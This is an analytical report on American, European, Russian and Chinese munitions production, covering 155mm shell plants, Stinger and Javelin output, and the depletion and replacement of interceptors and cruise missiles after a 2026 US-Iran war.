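The total is about 10,000 higher than the 36,000 finished shells reported for the same month. The published figure may leave out the Canadian bodies, since the two Pennsylvania plants alone account for exactly 36,000, or about 10,000 bodies a month may have been waiting for a later step.

The Mesquite plant attracted most of the criticism, and deserved much of it. The Army hired General Dynamics to set it up in November 2022 without inviting other bidders. To save time, officials knowingly took the risk of adapting available machinery designed for the older M107 shell instead of ordering a new line for the longer and heavier M795. The company began missing milestones within seven months, although the building opened in May 2024, only a year and a half after the contract. By March 2026 the Army had spent $469 million on the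 plant, which it had advertised as highly automated, without receiving one shell body that met its specifications.

General Dynamics now plans to invest $200 million of its own money and replace equipment from the Turkish company Repkon, according to Bloomberg reporting that Altman cites. The Army has lowered the plant's goal to 20,000 shell bodies a month and wants other suppliers to provide 9,000 more by December 2028. The inspectors noted that the Army had not explained how the Mesquite plant would get from zero to 20,000.

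Even so, Mesquite accounts for only a little more than half of the shortfall in steel bodies. If Mesquite had produced all 30,000, the total would still have been only about 76,000, because Scranton was having trouble upgrading its equipment and Ingersoll was also behind. Scranton fell 20,000 short even though it had made shell bodies for decades.

Filling plants have been easier to expand. Army Times (2026) reports that the Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. A new plant in Camden, Arkansas, should provide 50,000 of these, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, and one in Parsons, Kansas, another 12,000, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. That would leave about 78,000 for the modernized plant in Iowa. The 140,000 figure is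 filling capacity rather than a forecast of finished shells, since the Army's plans for steel bodies add up to only about 100,000 a month, and not before the end of 2028.

Explosives and propellant have caused delays too. *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* (Roaten, May 2024) reported that an Army official considered the slow start-up of explosive and propellant production a continuing problem. The approved suppliers of TNT, one of the two explosives used in the shell, are in Poland, Australia and India, according to a slide published by the NDIA, an American defense industry association. The Army also imports high-grade nitrocellulose, which encases the propellant. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that shortages of this material led the Army to resume making an older type of ammunition. It also reports that Major General John Reim, who oversees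 ammunition programs, called propelling charges the limiting factor in reaching 100,000 complete rounds a month.

The Army needs a lot of propellant because gunners use several charges per shot. It plans on four charges of its main type per shell, so its target of 100,000 shells a month would require 400,000 charges. The U.S. Army's *US Army awards key contracts to further enhance 155mm artillery production capacity* describes one set of contracts for 2.2 million charges, which would last only five and a half months at that rate. The reports from 2024, 2025 and 2026 probably describe shortages that overlapped, so making enough steel shell bodies might still leave the Army waiting for propellant. The Army has said much less about fuzes in its accounts of the delay.

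The guns also wear out. In October 2026 the Army was looking for more companies to make howitzer barrels, amid concern that the only government plant could not meet demand, according to Peck's *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026).

### How fast shell output grew in the United States, Europe and Russia

American shell output grew by a factor of about 2.6 in the four years after the invasion, while the plan was for a factor of seven. That growth is equivalent to doubling about every three years, but it was uneven. Early on, output doubled in less than two years as the Army expanded plants it already had, but there was no net growth from mid-2024 to March 2026. Projecting the early pace forward from 40,000 shells a month in mid-2024 would have put output above 70,000 by March 2026, about twice what the Army achieved.

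European governments also missed their first deadline. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine one million shells within a year, but it delivered roughly half of them on time. The European Commission said in January 2024 that the EU's factories could make about a million shells a year, and it aimed for two million by the end of 2025. Most estimates of prewar capacity are around 300,000 a year or lower, so Europe's growth looks faster than America's. But the Commission was promoting its own subsidies, and it was reporting capacity, which can differ greatly from deliveries, as the American plants show.

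In March 2024, CNN reported a NATO intelligence estimate that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery munitions a month, or three million a year, while the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. The Russian figure covers several calibers and may include old shells that factories refurbished, so the ratio of 2.5 to 1 does not compare identical products. The estimate also comes from NATO, which wanted its members to spend more on ammunition. Still, Russia's lead was probably real, because its army was firing far more shells than Ukraine's over long periods.

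NATO officials estimated at the time that Russia fired about 10,000 shells a day and Ukraine about 2,000. Russia's rate comes to about 3.65 million a year, more than its estimated production, and it made up the difference with old stocks and shells from North Korea. Ukraine's rate comes to about 60,000 a month, more than American factories have made in any month of the war. Ukraine was rationing its shells and would have fired more if it had had them. It made up part of the shortage with small drones.

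### Restarting Stinger and speeding up Javelin

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, shows how hard it is to revive a neglected production line. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the Pentagon had not bought a Stinger for 18 years. Its stocks were full, and it was refurbishing old missiles while developing a replacement. Loidolt found that the line had started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders, and that foreign customers had supplied many of the rare parts themselves.

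In April 2022 Raytheon's chief executive told analysts that some components of the Stinger missile were no longer on sale, according to the defense publisher Janes. He said the company would have to redesign electronics in the missile and its seeker, the part that finds the target. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of the skilled ones had retired. AVweb's *Seniors Guide New Missile Production For Ukraine* reports that Raytheon brought back former employees in their 70s to teach the new staff. Solid rocket motors were also scarce.

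The Pentagon ordered new Stinger missiles within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022, so paperwork did not cause the long wait for deliveries. Inside Defense reports that the contract covered 1,300 missiles, with production to run through June 2026. Officials at first thought production could resume in 2023, but later estimates put delivery at mid-2026 at the earliest, four years after the order. The United States eventually sent Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers, so this order would replace fewer than half.

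The Army planned to make 60 Stingers a month by 2025, a 50 percent increase, according to Janes. At that rate, replacing 3,000 would take more than four years even if foreign customers received none. Raytheon (2026) announced in July that it was working with German and Dutch companies to double production, but did not give the current rate or a completion date. Much of the new output will go abroad. Forecast International's *Sustaining the Stinger* (2026) reports that the Army expects to begin producing the replacement missile by 2028, so the Army has little reason to rebuild its old Stinger stock in full.

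The Javelin anti-tank missile was already in production, but at a slow rate. TWZ's *Production Of In-Demand Javelin Missiles Set To Almost Double* reports that in May 2022 the manufacturers planned to raise output from 2,100 missiles a year to 4,000, which they thought might take a couple of years. By 2024 output had risen by only 14 percent, to roughly 2,400. Loidolt attributes the delay to shortages of rocket motors, workers and test equipment. The line's maximum production rate fell for a time after the invasion.

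The manufacturers then spent longer preparing their suppliers. Lockheed Martin's *Scaling Up Javelin Supply Chain* (2026) describes a network of nearly 100 parts suppliers and 25 major subcontractors, each of which needed eight to ten months to add tools, test equipment or floor space. In October 2026, the manufacturers announced that annual output had nearly doubled in two years, but they did not publish the number (Δημητράτος, *Javelin*, 2026). If output started at about 2,400 a year, they have probably come close to their original goal of 4,000, more than four years after setting it.

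More complicated weapons did not always take longer to produce in larger numbers. Output of GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket, grew by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, almost three times the growth in Javelin output. The Army and foreign customers had ordered more than 26,000 of the rockets in the five years before the invasion, so the manufacturer had already stocked up on computer chips that were going out of production and begun adding a second supplier of rocket motors.

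### Did aid to Ukraine empty American arsenals?

Trump administration officials have blamed aid to Ukraine for the American munitions shortage. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, published in July 2026, concludes that the aid was a minor factor "with one important exception." Of 102 kinds of equipment on the Pentagon's list of aid to Ukraine, only four had a role in the air war against Iran: Patriot interceptors, Stingers, ATACMS ballistic missiles and HARM missiles, which home in on radars. Most of the rest was for ground combat.

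The exception is most likely the Patriot interceptor, although CSIS does not name it outright. Ukraine received about 600 of these interceptors, and the United States later used about half of its own prewar stock against Iran. Not all 600 came from American stocks, since some were newly made and others came from Europe. Sending new missiles still delayed deliveries to other customers, because the Pentagon moved Ukraine ahead of them. The transfers made a serious shortage worse, although the war with Iran used far more Patriots.

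Stingers were the greatest loss as a share of stock, and most of them went to Ukraine. This loss matters less for the wars CSIS considers, because American forces sent only a few Stingers to the Middle East and are due to receive newer short-range air defenses.

| Weapon | Sent to Ukraine | Main reason American stocks are low |
|---|---|---|
| 155 mm shells | Over 3 million | Aid to Ukraine, then slow production |
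| Stinger | Over 3,000 | Aid to Ukraine, after 18 years without American orders |
| Javelin | Over 10,000 | Aid to Ukraine, then slow production |
| Patriot | About 600 | War with Iran, with aid to Ukraine a lesser cause |
| ATACMS | Between 50 and several hundred | Aid to Ukraine, but the Army is buying a successor |
| HARM | Number unknown | Not low: the United States has a large stock |
| THAAD interceptors | None | Wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 |
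| Tomahawk and JASSM | None | War with Iran, other strikes and, for Tomahawk, low orders |
| LRASM anti-ship missile | None | Low orders |

CSIS experts have at times given aid to Ukraine more weight than the 2026 analysis does. A January 2023 CSIS study, republished by The Republic of Agora (2023), described American stocks of Stingers, 155 mm howitzers and shells, and Javelin launchers as depleted. Mark Cancian, a coauthor of the 2026 analysis, told Federal News Network (2026) that many inventories were exhausted supporting Ukraine. These statements are compatible with the 2026 analysis if they refer to ground weapons, because that analysis is about the missiles the United States would need most in a war with China, where howitzers and Javelins would play a smaller part.

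The officials therefore have a good case on shells, Stingers and Javelins, a partial one on Patriots and almost none on long-range missiles. The missing shells would matter much more in a war in Korea or Europe than they do in CSIS's assessment. But aid to Ukraine also paid for new factories. By September 2024 the Pentagon had invested $5.3 billion in expanding munitions production, and emergency spending bills passed because of the war funded the Mesquite plant. Without the war, the Army would have kept its shells but had much less reason to expand production beyond 14,000 a month.

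Orders were low long before either war. After the Cold War, the Pentagon planned for short regional conflicts and encouraged defense companies to merge, and the number of large aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5. The military services preferred spending on ships and aircraft, which last 30 years, to spending on missiles that might sit in a bunker until they expired. Planning is still weak; in November 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reported GAO's finding that the Pentagon has no overall plan connecting munitions production and funding to what the military needs.

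## American interceptors and cruise missiles after the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, while Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases. A ceasefire began on April 8 and collapsed on July 8. Iran then resumed frequent attacks, one of which killed American troops in Jordan (Dunlop, 2026, *Renewed Iran war raises US missile supply concerns*). According to *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), the fighting had paused again by November 10, and President Trump was considering whether to resume it.

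The six most important missiles here are the Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles and four interceptors. The ground-based Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) interceptors target incoming ballistic missiles, and THAAD reaches higher and farther. Navy ships fire the SM-3 at ballistic missiles and the SM-6 mainly at aircraft and cruise missiles.

### What the war used

The Pentagon had not confirmed any of CSIS's stock estimates by late July, according to Army Times (2026). CSIS published its first full set in April in *Last Rounds?*, and the website Uncrowned Armory lists several of the numbers. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports CSIS's newer interceptor figures from late July. The main rival estimates come from *Arsenal of Procrastination* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank JINSA. In the table, CSIS's April figures for missiles left and JINSA's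 prewar stocks are calculated from the other numbers in the same row.

| Missile | Estimate | Prewar stock | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | CSIS, April | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 900–1,270 |
| Patriot | JINSA, July | 2,300 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Patriot | CSIS, late July | – | – | 759–827 |
| THAAD | CSIS, April | 360 | 190–290 | 70–170 |
| THAAD | JINSA, July | 384 | 200 | 184 |
| THAAD | CSIS, late July | 452 | – | 234–278 |
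| Tomahawk | CSIS, April | – | over 1,000 | – |
| Tomahawk | JINSA, July | 3,100 | 850 | 2,250 |
| JASSM | CSIS, April | – | about 1,100 | – |
| JASSM (extended range only) | JINSA, July | 2,600 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| SM-3 | CSIS, April | – | 130–250 | – |

CSIS uses budget papers to count the missiles delivered since fiscal year 2005, assuming that a missile lasts 20 years. It deducts 5 percent for tests and training, then subtracts the missiles fired in earlier campaigns or given to Ukraine. For wartime use of Tomahawk and JASSM, CSIS relies on what officials told reporters. It has to estimate interceptor use from Pentagon and Gulf figures, the forces in the region and past practice, so those ranges are wide. Ruhe and Cicurel rely on newspaper reports throughout, and their single figures look more precise than they are.

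Most of the disagreements come from differences in dates and definitions. JINSA's figure of 850 Tomahawks comes from a *Washington Post* article published on March 27, with more than a week of bombing still to come. The *Wall Street Journal*'s later figure of more than 1,000 is better. JINSA's study appeared in July, but its Patriot estimate covers only the first 39 days of the war. CSIS's lower figure for late July includes the renewed fighting. In September the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) likewise concluded that the war had used up two-thirds of American missile interceptors, according to *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (Oliverio, 2026).

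CSIS's estimate of the remaining THAAD interceptors rose between April and July, even though the fighting had resumed. This is probably because CSIS raised its prewar figure from 360 to 452. In April, it believed that American forces had received no THAAD interceptors since August 2023. By May, Cancian and Park had newer budget papers showing that deliveries had already restarted, apparently because the Pentagon had moved American orders ahead of allied orders. Ruhe and Cicurel still used the old delivery schedule in July, so their figure of 184 is probably too low.

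The two think tanks agree on how many JASSMs were used but not on what share of the stock that was. Ruhe and Cicurel count only the extended-range version and put the share at 42 percent. CSIS puts it at about a third, probably because it includes older versions.

Estimates of ship-based missile use are the least certain. Particle.news' *Report Says Iran War Depleted Key U.S. Missiles, Creating Short-Term Risk* says CSIS estimated in April that about 20 percent of the SM-3 and SM-6 stocks had been used. Pentagon sources later told CNN that actual use was near the low end of CSIS's range, which would mean about 130 SM-3s. Most of Iran's fire was aimed at the Gulf states, and the American ships were too far away to intercept much of it. CSIS's July estimate of about a third also includes the older SM-2.

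EconoTimes' *U.S. Iran Campaign Estimate Hits $33.4 Billion as Munitions Stocks Tighten* (2026) reports two official estimates for the munitions used. An inspector general valued those used by June 29 at $22.3 billion, while CBO put the cost of replacing everything used by August 1 at $21.7 billion. CBO's figure is lower even though it covers an extra month, so the two offices must have priced or counted the munitions differently. By CBO's estimate, munitions account for more than half of the $38 billion that ABC News' *Iran war costs $38 billion as CBO warns of higher inflation* (2026) gives as the minimum cost of the war through July.

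### Were there enough missiles left?

CSIS argued in April that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible continuation of the war with Iran. Munitions use had fallen steeply after the first days. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but after a week its drone launches were down 83 percent and its missile launches 90 percent. American aircraft also switched to cheaper weapons once they had destroyed much of Iran's air defense. A guided bomb costing less than $100,000 carries the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM, but the aircraft has to fly much closer to the target.

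The events of July suggest that conclusion is too optimistic for interceptors. Ruhe and Cicurel quote an American official who told the *Washington Post* on July 20 that the military did not have enough munitions "to safely sustain operations". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) reports that the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East. Despite these transfers, Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran that month because of a shortage of interceptors. The administration has at times denied a shortage.

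Commanders may start to ration interceptors long before they run out. Park warned in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that low stocks might force the United States and its partners to take more risks. Defenders usually fire two interceptors at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, both miss 4 percent of the time, while a single interceptor misses 20 percent of the time. Firing one instead of two would make the stock last twice as long but let through five times as many missiles.

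The cruise missile shortage matters less against Iran than it would against China, whose air defenses would make it dangerous to fly close enough to drop cheap bombs. CSIS warns that American forces may have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles (Fletcher, 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem*). The Pentagon also sent most of its extended-range JASSMs to the Middle East, and Ruhe and Cicurel estimate that only about 425 remained elsewhere.

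### How long replacement takes

Exports lengthen the time the United States needs to replace the interceptors it has used. The THAAD factory makes 96 interceptors a year. If the United States used 200 and keeps all new production, replacing them takes 200 ÷ 96 = 2.1 years. If half of the output is exported, it takes 4.2 years.

Allies have a strong claim to some of that output. Saudi Arabia ordered 360 THAAD interceptors in 2017 and has received only some of them, and the United Arab Emirates bought 96 in 2022. Both countries used much of their stocks against Iran.

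Cancian and Park expect the American stock of THAAD interceptors to recover by the end of 2029, about 3.6 years after their May analysis. The United States would then be receiving an average of only 56 interceptors a year over that period, well below the factory's rate, partly because its past orders were small. The Pentagon planned to buy 37 in fiscal year 2026, according to CSIS's *The United States Is Set to Buy More THAAD Interceptors*. It has requested 857 for 2027, but the first of those are not due until mid-2029.

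Output of the PAC-3, the current family of Patriot interceptors, is about 650 a year, and half goes abroad. At the remaining 325 a year, replacing 1,200 would take the United States 3.7 years. This is close to CSIS's forecast of 2029, but Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) notes that the forecast assumed the war would not resume, and puts American deliveries in fiscal year 2026 at 172, about half of the 325 assumed here.

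After the fighting in July, the Patriot stock was about 1,540 missiles below its prewar level. At 325 a year, closing that gap would take 4.7 years, until the spring of 2031. Higher output should bring the date forward, but the first missiles from the very large 2027 order are not due until May 2029. Ruhe and Cicurel calculate from past orders that American forces will receive about 270 a year until then. At that rate, the stock would still be about 800 short when the large order started to arrive, and it would probably not recover until 2030.

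| Missile | Used or missing | Annual output | Share kept | Formula gives | CSIS's date (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD | 200 | 96 | all | 2.1 years | end of 2029 |
| THAAD | 200 | 96 | half | 4.2 years | end of 2029 |
| PAC-3, first 39 days | 1,200 | 650 | half | 3.7 years | 2029 |
| PAC-3, after July | 1,540 | 650 | half | 4.7 years | – |
| Tomahawk | 1,000 | 207 | all | 4.8 years | late 2030 |
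| JASSM | 1,100 | 860 | all | 1.3 years | within about a year |

The Tomahawk results agree well. The row assumes that the United States keeps every missile. That is close to current policy, since Japan may have to wait up to two more years for the 400 it ordered.

CSIS's date for JASSM looks optimistic because the table uses the maximum production rate of 860 a year, at which recovery takes 15 months. Ruhe and Cicurel expect deliveries to average only about 370 a year through fiscal year 2029, and at that rate recovery would take three years. CSIS expects SM-3 and SM-6 stocks to recover in early 2029, because past orders were small and new ones take 36 to 39 months to start arriving.

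Replacing the missiles used in the war would only restore a stock that many analysts already considered too small. Ruhe and Cicurel want the United States to hold 3.5 times what it used in the first 39 days, including 4,200 PAC-3s. They assume that a six-week war with China would use twice as many missiles as the war with Iran, and that a smaller war elsewhere would use as many as the war with Iran. The rest would be a reserve. They describe the doubling as a back-of-the-envelope assumption. They calculate that reaching the PAC-3 target would take about five years at the current production rate if the United States kept every missile. If half went abroad, it would take more than nine years.

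### Why the factories made so few

Missile production was low because the Pentagon was ordering few missiles. In fiscal year 2026 it bought 341 PAC-3s from a line that can make 650 a year with one shift a day. It bought 37 THAAD interceptors, compared with a one-shift rate of 48, and about 60 Tomahawks, compared with a one-shift rate of 250. JASSM was the exception, with orders of about 550 a year, compared with a one-shift rate of 325.

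More orders alone would not have been enough, because these missiles are hard to make. McGinn and Dilts of CSIS argue that the Pentagon designed them for performance and neither designed nor funded them for mass production. To save money, manufacturers often build the seeker, processor and data link into the body of the missile. Upgrading one part can then require years of retesting the whole missile.

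Many parts have only one approved supplier, so a late rocket motor or seeker sensor can hold up an otherwise finished interceptor. Adding a second supplier would help, but Ruhe and Cicurel point out that its parts may also need years of testing and certification.

A shortage of skilled workers also limits production. Despite automation, final assembly of a PAC-3 needs welders, electricians, machinists and ordnance technicians who can do precise work by hand. Companies let many such workers go when orders fell after the Cold War, and training replacements can take years. Nearly 15 percent of defense industry workers left in 2024, more than double the rate in other manufacturing.

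When a production line is already at capacity, new orders mostly add to the backlog. CSIS found that the wait for the first missile from a new order had grown from about 24 months to 36 months or more as orders outgrew capacity. The 857 THAAD interceptors requested for 2027 would take almost nine years to make at the present rate of 96 a year, or a little over two years at the planned rate of 400. Budgets passed before fiscal year 2024 paid for the missiles delivered in 2026, so Congress could have done little during the war to change that year's deliveries.

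### The agreements and contracts of 2026

In January 2026, before the war, the Pentagon began signing framework agreements with Lockheed Martin and RTX, the parent company of Raytheon, to expand production. Large contracts followed in the summer.

| Missile | Recent capacity per year | Goal per year | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 | 600–650 | 2,000 by 2030 | up to $58.6 billion (July) |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | up to $35 billion (June) |
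| Tomahawk | about 600 | over 1,000 | $22.9 billion (August) |
| SM-6 | 125 with one shift | over 500 | – |
| SM-3 | 72 with one shift | two to four times current output | $745 million for one version (August) |
| JASSM | 860 | no agreement | – |

If Lockheed Martin reaches 2,000 PAC-3s a year by 2030, its capacity will have doubled about every two and a half years. The company has started building a missile plant in Troy, Alabama, to reach that rate, which suggests that its existing plants could not reach it.

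The PAC-3 and THAAD contracts are "undefinitized", which means that work can begin before the two sides settle the price and other terms. This saves months of negotiation, but the Pentagon gives up some bargaining power. The headline sums are maximums, and some of the missiles will go abroad. Of a $4.76 billion PAC-3 award in April, $4.5 billion was for missiles already promised to foreign buyers.

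The companies have begun to invest. Lockheed Martin has committed more than $9 billion to new capacity, and L3Harris has pledged over $1 billion to expand a rocket motor site in Virginia. Capital spending by the listed companies with framework agreements was 31 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to CSIS. That figure is only weak evidence of investment in missiles, because it includes spending by the large civilian businesses of RTX, Boeing and Honeywell.

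The Pentagon wanted still faster growth and gave companies 21 days to propose ways to achieve it. Twenty-six days after the deadline, it had not published the results (Oliverio, 2026, *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*). GAO found in November that no single Pentagon office is in charge of fixing the shortage (John, 2026, *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*).

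Allied factories could eventually help. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries already makes PAC-3s in Japan under license. In July, Trump announced that Ukraine could produce Patriot interceptors too. It is unclear whether the license covers the PAC-3, and a new production line would need time to reach useful numbers.

### Funding that depends on Congress

Congress's fiscal year 2026 spending bill let the Pentagon sign multiyear contracts for eight types of missile, including all six discussed here, but Congress still has to provide most of the money. The White House requested $95 billion for munitions in fiscal year 2027, and on June 24 it asked for another $21 billion to replace munitions used in the first 39 days of the war. That request came two weeks before the fighting resumed, so it could not cover the interceptors fired in July.

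Much of the 2027 money is in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority, but only if few of the majority party's members vote against it. Of the 3,203 PAC-3s requested for 2027, 2,936 depend on that bill. If it fails and Congress adds nothing elsewhere, the Pentagon could buy only 267, fewer than the 341 it bought the year before. In late August it was still uncertain whether the bill would pass.

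This uncertainty affects investment in factories as well as missile orders. When Trump met the manufacturers in June, they stressed that they needed appropriations, not just framework agreements, to justify the investment. A one-time emergency bill is not enough either, because a factory needs many years of orders to pay for itself. *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, calls the 2027 budget necessary but insufficient for closing the gap.

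### Cheaper missiles

The Pentagon is also trying to avoid the problem by buying missiles that are easier to make. About 49 percent of the guided munitions it requested for 2027 cost less than $600,000 each, and its plans would raise that share to over 70 percent by 2031.

| Program | Weapon | Planned number | Status or first deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of Affordable Mass Missiles (FAMM) | Air-launched cruise missiles | over 27,000 requested over five years | 1,000 requested in 2027 |
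| Low-Cost Containerized Missiles (LCCM) | Ground-launched cruise missiles | about 10,000 by the start of 2030 | first 1,000 from Anduril due in 2027 |
| Multi-Mission Affordable Capacity Effector (MACE) | Air-launched hypersonic missiles | about 4,500 through 2031 | 50 prototypes ordered in June 2026 |
| Army low-cost interceptor | Interceptors under $1 million each | not announced | first test firings planned for fall 2026 |
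| Missile Defense Agency low-cost interceptor | Interceptors under $750,000 each | not announced | request for proposals in September 2025 |

The two cruise missile programs are the furthest along. Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) reports that the LCCM agreements were announced on May 13, 2026. Anduril, a defense technology company founded in 2017, is due to deliver its first 1,000 missiles in 2027, about seven to 19 months after the announcement. The first Tomahawk from a new order takes 34 months from contract signing, while the LCCM period is counted from the framework agreement, which comes before the contract.

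Much of the difference comes from simpler designs. The companies developed these missiles for fast, repeatable production, using methods closer to those of commercial industry. The missiles also have no backlog of older orders, whereas a new Tomahawk order has to wait behind earlier ones for the Navy and several allies. The Pentagon has spread the LCCM work across four companies (Anduril, CoAspire, Leidos and Zone 5), so a delay at one doesn't have to stop the program.

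The Army plans to go further with its interceptor by dividing the missile into sections and buying the design rights to them, so that it can hire a second manufacturer for any section whose production falls behind. If this works, it would remove one of the main causes of delay in the older missiles.

### Doubts about the cheap missiles

The planned delivery dates assume much faster growth than American missile makers have managed recently. The Air Force wants to go from 1,000 FAMM missiles in 2027 to more than 5,000 in 2028. Javelin output rose by only about 14 percent between 2022 and 2024, even on an established production line. Several of the new companies have never built missiles by the thousand. They need factories, suppliers and steady funding, but the law that allows multiyear contracts for the older missiles does not cover FAMM or LCCM.

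*There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) reports that experts do not expect low-cost weapons to fix the shortage immediately. McGinn and Dilts are more hopeful, and think deliveries over 18 to 24 months could reduce the near-term risk while production of the older missiles grows. They want rigorous testing first, and note that commanders trust weapons they have already used. A cheap missile that rarely gets through air defenses could also cost more per target destroyed than a Tomahawk. For example, if a $400,000 missile reaches its target one time in ten, each hit costs $4 million.

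Cheap cruise missiles would also not ease the shortage in missile defense, which is the most severe. Stopping a ballistic missile is harder than hitting a building, and a low-cost interceptor still needs a rocket motor and a seeker, so its production may be held back by the same parts shortages as the Patriot's. Lockheed Martin has announced a version of the PAC-3 at less than half the price and promises to build it "in record time".

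Cheap drone interceptors such as the Merops are already available, but they save few Patriots because American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones. According to CSIS, American forces mostly used guns and air-to-air missiles against them, and some of the missiles cost $1 million each.

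## Chinese missile factories and the demands of a war over Taiwan

China publishes no missile production figures, so outsiders infer output from American intelligence estimates, satellite photographs and company accounts. Only the intelligence estimates include numbers of missiles, and they cover China's stockpile rather than its annual production.

### The Pentagon's missile count

The Pentagon estimated in December 2024 that China's Rocket Force, which operates its land-based nuclear and conventional missiles, had about 3,500 missiles. According to Asia Times, that was almost 50 percent more than four years earlier. That implies a starting stock of about 2,350 and a net gain of roughly 1,150 missiles, or just under 300 a year. The report also breaks the arsenal down by range and gives the number of launchers.

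| Type | Range | Launchers | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | up to 1,000 km | 300 | 900 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,000–3,000 km | 300 | 1,300 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 3,000–5,500 km | 250 | 500 |
| Intercontinental ballistic | over 5,500 km | 550 | 400 |
| Ground-launched cruise | over 1,500 km | 150 | 400 |
| Total | | 1,550 | 3,500 |

Launchers limit how many missiles China can fire at once. The medium-range force has more than four missiles for each launcher, so it could reload several times. The intercontinental force has more launchers than missiles because many of its new silos are empty. The Pentagon judged in its next report that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos, according to the summary in *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026).

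Production must be higher than the net gain, because some new missiles only replace those that China retires or fires in tests. If China retired 5 percent of its stock each year, or about 150 missiles, its factories would have made about 440 a year for the Rocket Force. The factories also supply the other services, whose missiles the Pentagon's total excludes. The total therefore omits the army's PCH191 rocket launcher, whose 280-kilometer range is enough to cross the Taiwan Strait.

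The United States ordered nearly 600 JASSM and Tomahawk cruise missiles a year over the past decade, about twice the Rocket Force's net gain. This weakens the case for assuming a very large Chinese lead, but it doesn't show that American missile output is higher, because the count leaves out much of China's production. The estimates are also old. Erickson notes that much of the data in the December 2025 report ends in late 2024 or early 2025.

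### What satellite photographs show

CNN's *'A new arms race'*, from November 2025, is the most detailed public study of the factories. It covers 136 sites, 99 linked to missile manufacturing and 37 Rocket Force bases. It found that 65 of the manufacturing sites and 22 of the bases, 64 percent of the total, had expanded since 2020. Together they had added more than 21 million square feet (about 2 million square meters) of floor space.

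The pace of expansion at the Chinese missile production sites CNN studied nearly doubled in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. CNN's reporters began with public records on CASC (China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation) and CASIC (China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation), the country's two main state-owned missile groups. One government notice mentioned a construction project in Shaanxi province for a CASC academy that makes solid-fuel rockets, and others gave its size and rough location. The reporters found the site in satellite images, which already showed blast walls like those at other missile plants. They then measured the building area added at each site every year.

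This is good evidence that China has invested heavily in its missile industry and of when it did so, but much weaker evidence of how many missiles the industry makes. The sites include research and testing centers as well as factories, and CASC also builds satellites and space rockets. Military sales made up only 30 percent of CASC's revenue in 2024, according to Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024*, an annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). CNN also gives no figure for the floor space in 2020, which is needed to calculate the overall percentage increase.

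One Beijing site that helps make the DF-26, a ballistic missile that can reach Guam, grew by nearly 50 percent. Its output could have grown by far more if the new buildings removed a bottleneck, or not at all if they are offices or if the supply of rocket motors limits production. Experts told CNN that the new space could bring "potentially exponential" growth in capacity, but that is a guess about what the new buildings contain. The American shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, would have looked successful in satellite images even while it made no usable shell bodies.

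Satellite images are better for counting things that stand outdoors, and missiles are easier to keep under a roof than fighters because they are smaller. In *What Satellite Imagery Can Tell Us About China's Military Build Up*, Dahm (2026) counted almost 200 aircraft at eight Chinese air bases during a single exercise, but could not see any that were in hangars. Dahm also puts production of China's J-20 stealth fighter at more than 100 a year, but qualifies that figure with "word is", so it probably rests on other reports and not on the photographs of the factory.

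### What company accounts show

In 2026 Bloomberg examined filings from nearly 400 listed Chinese companies and tied about 80 of them directly to the missile supply chain, with products ranging from infrared sensors to stealth coatings. Asia Times puts the number at 81, more than double that in 2013. These companies' combined sales rose 20 percent in 2025 to 189 billion yuan ($28 billion), and nearly 40 percent of them had record revenues, while sales at China's 300 largest listed companies fell. Bloomberg inferred that missile production was growing at its fastest pace since Xi Jinping became president in 2013.

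The inference is reasonable, but it can't yield a missile count because the sales figure covers everything these companies sell. Their sales rose by about 31.5 billion yuan. Missile sales would have risen 80 percent if missile parts made up a quarter of sales in 2024 and accounted for all of the growth, but not at all if the growth came from other products. The weak sales of other large Chinese companies make it less likely that civilian demand explains all of the growth, but some of it could have come from sensors and coatings for drones and aircraft. The rise in the number of suppliers since 2013 may partly reflect more companies going public or disclosing military work.

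The financial results of the big state-owned groups look much weaker. Scarazzato and colleagues found that the arms revenues of the eight Chinese companies in SIPRI's ranking fell 10 percent in 2024, to $88.3 billion, the largest fall for any country. Corruption investigations had led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts. Revenue fell 31 percent at NORINCO, the main maker of land weapons, and 16 percent at CASC.

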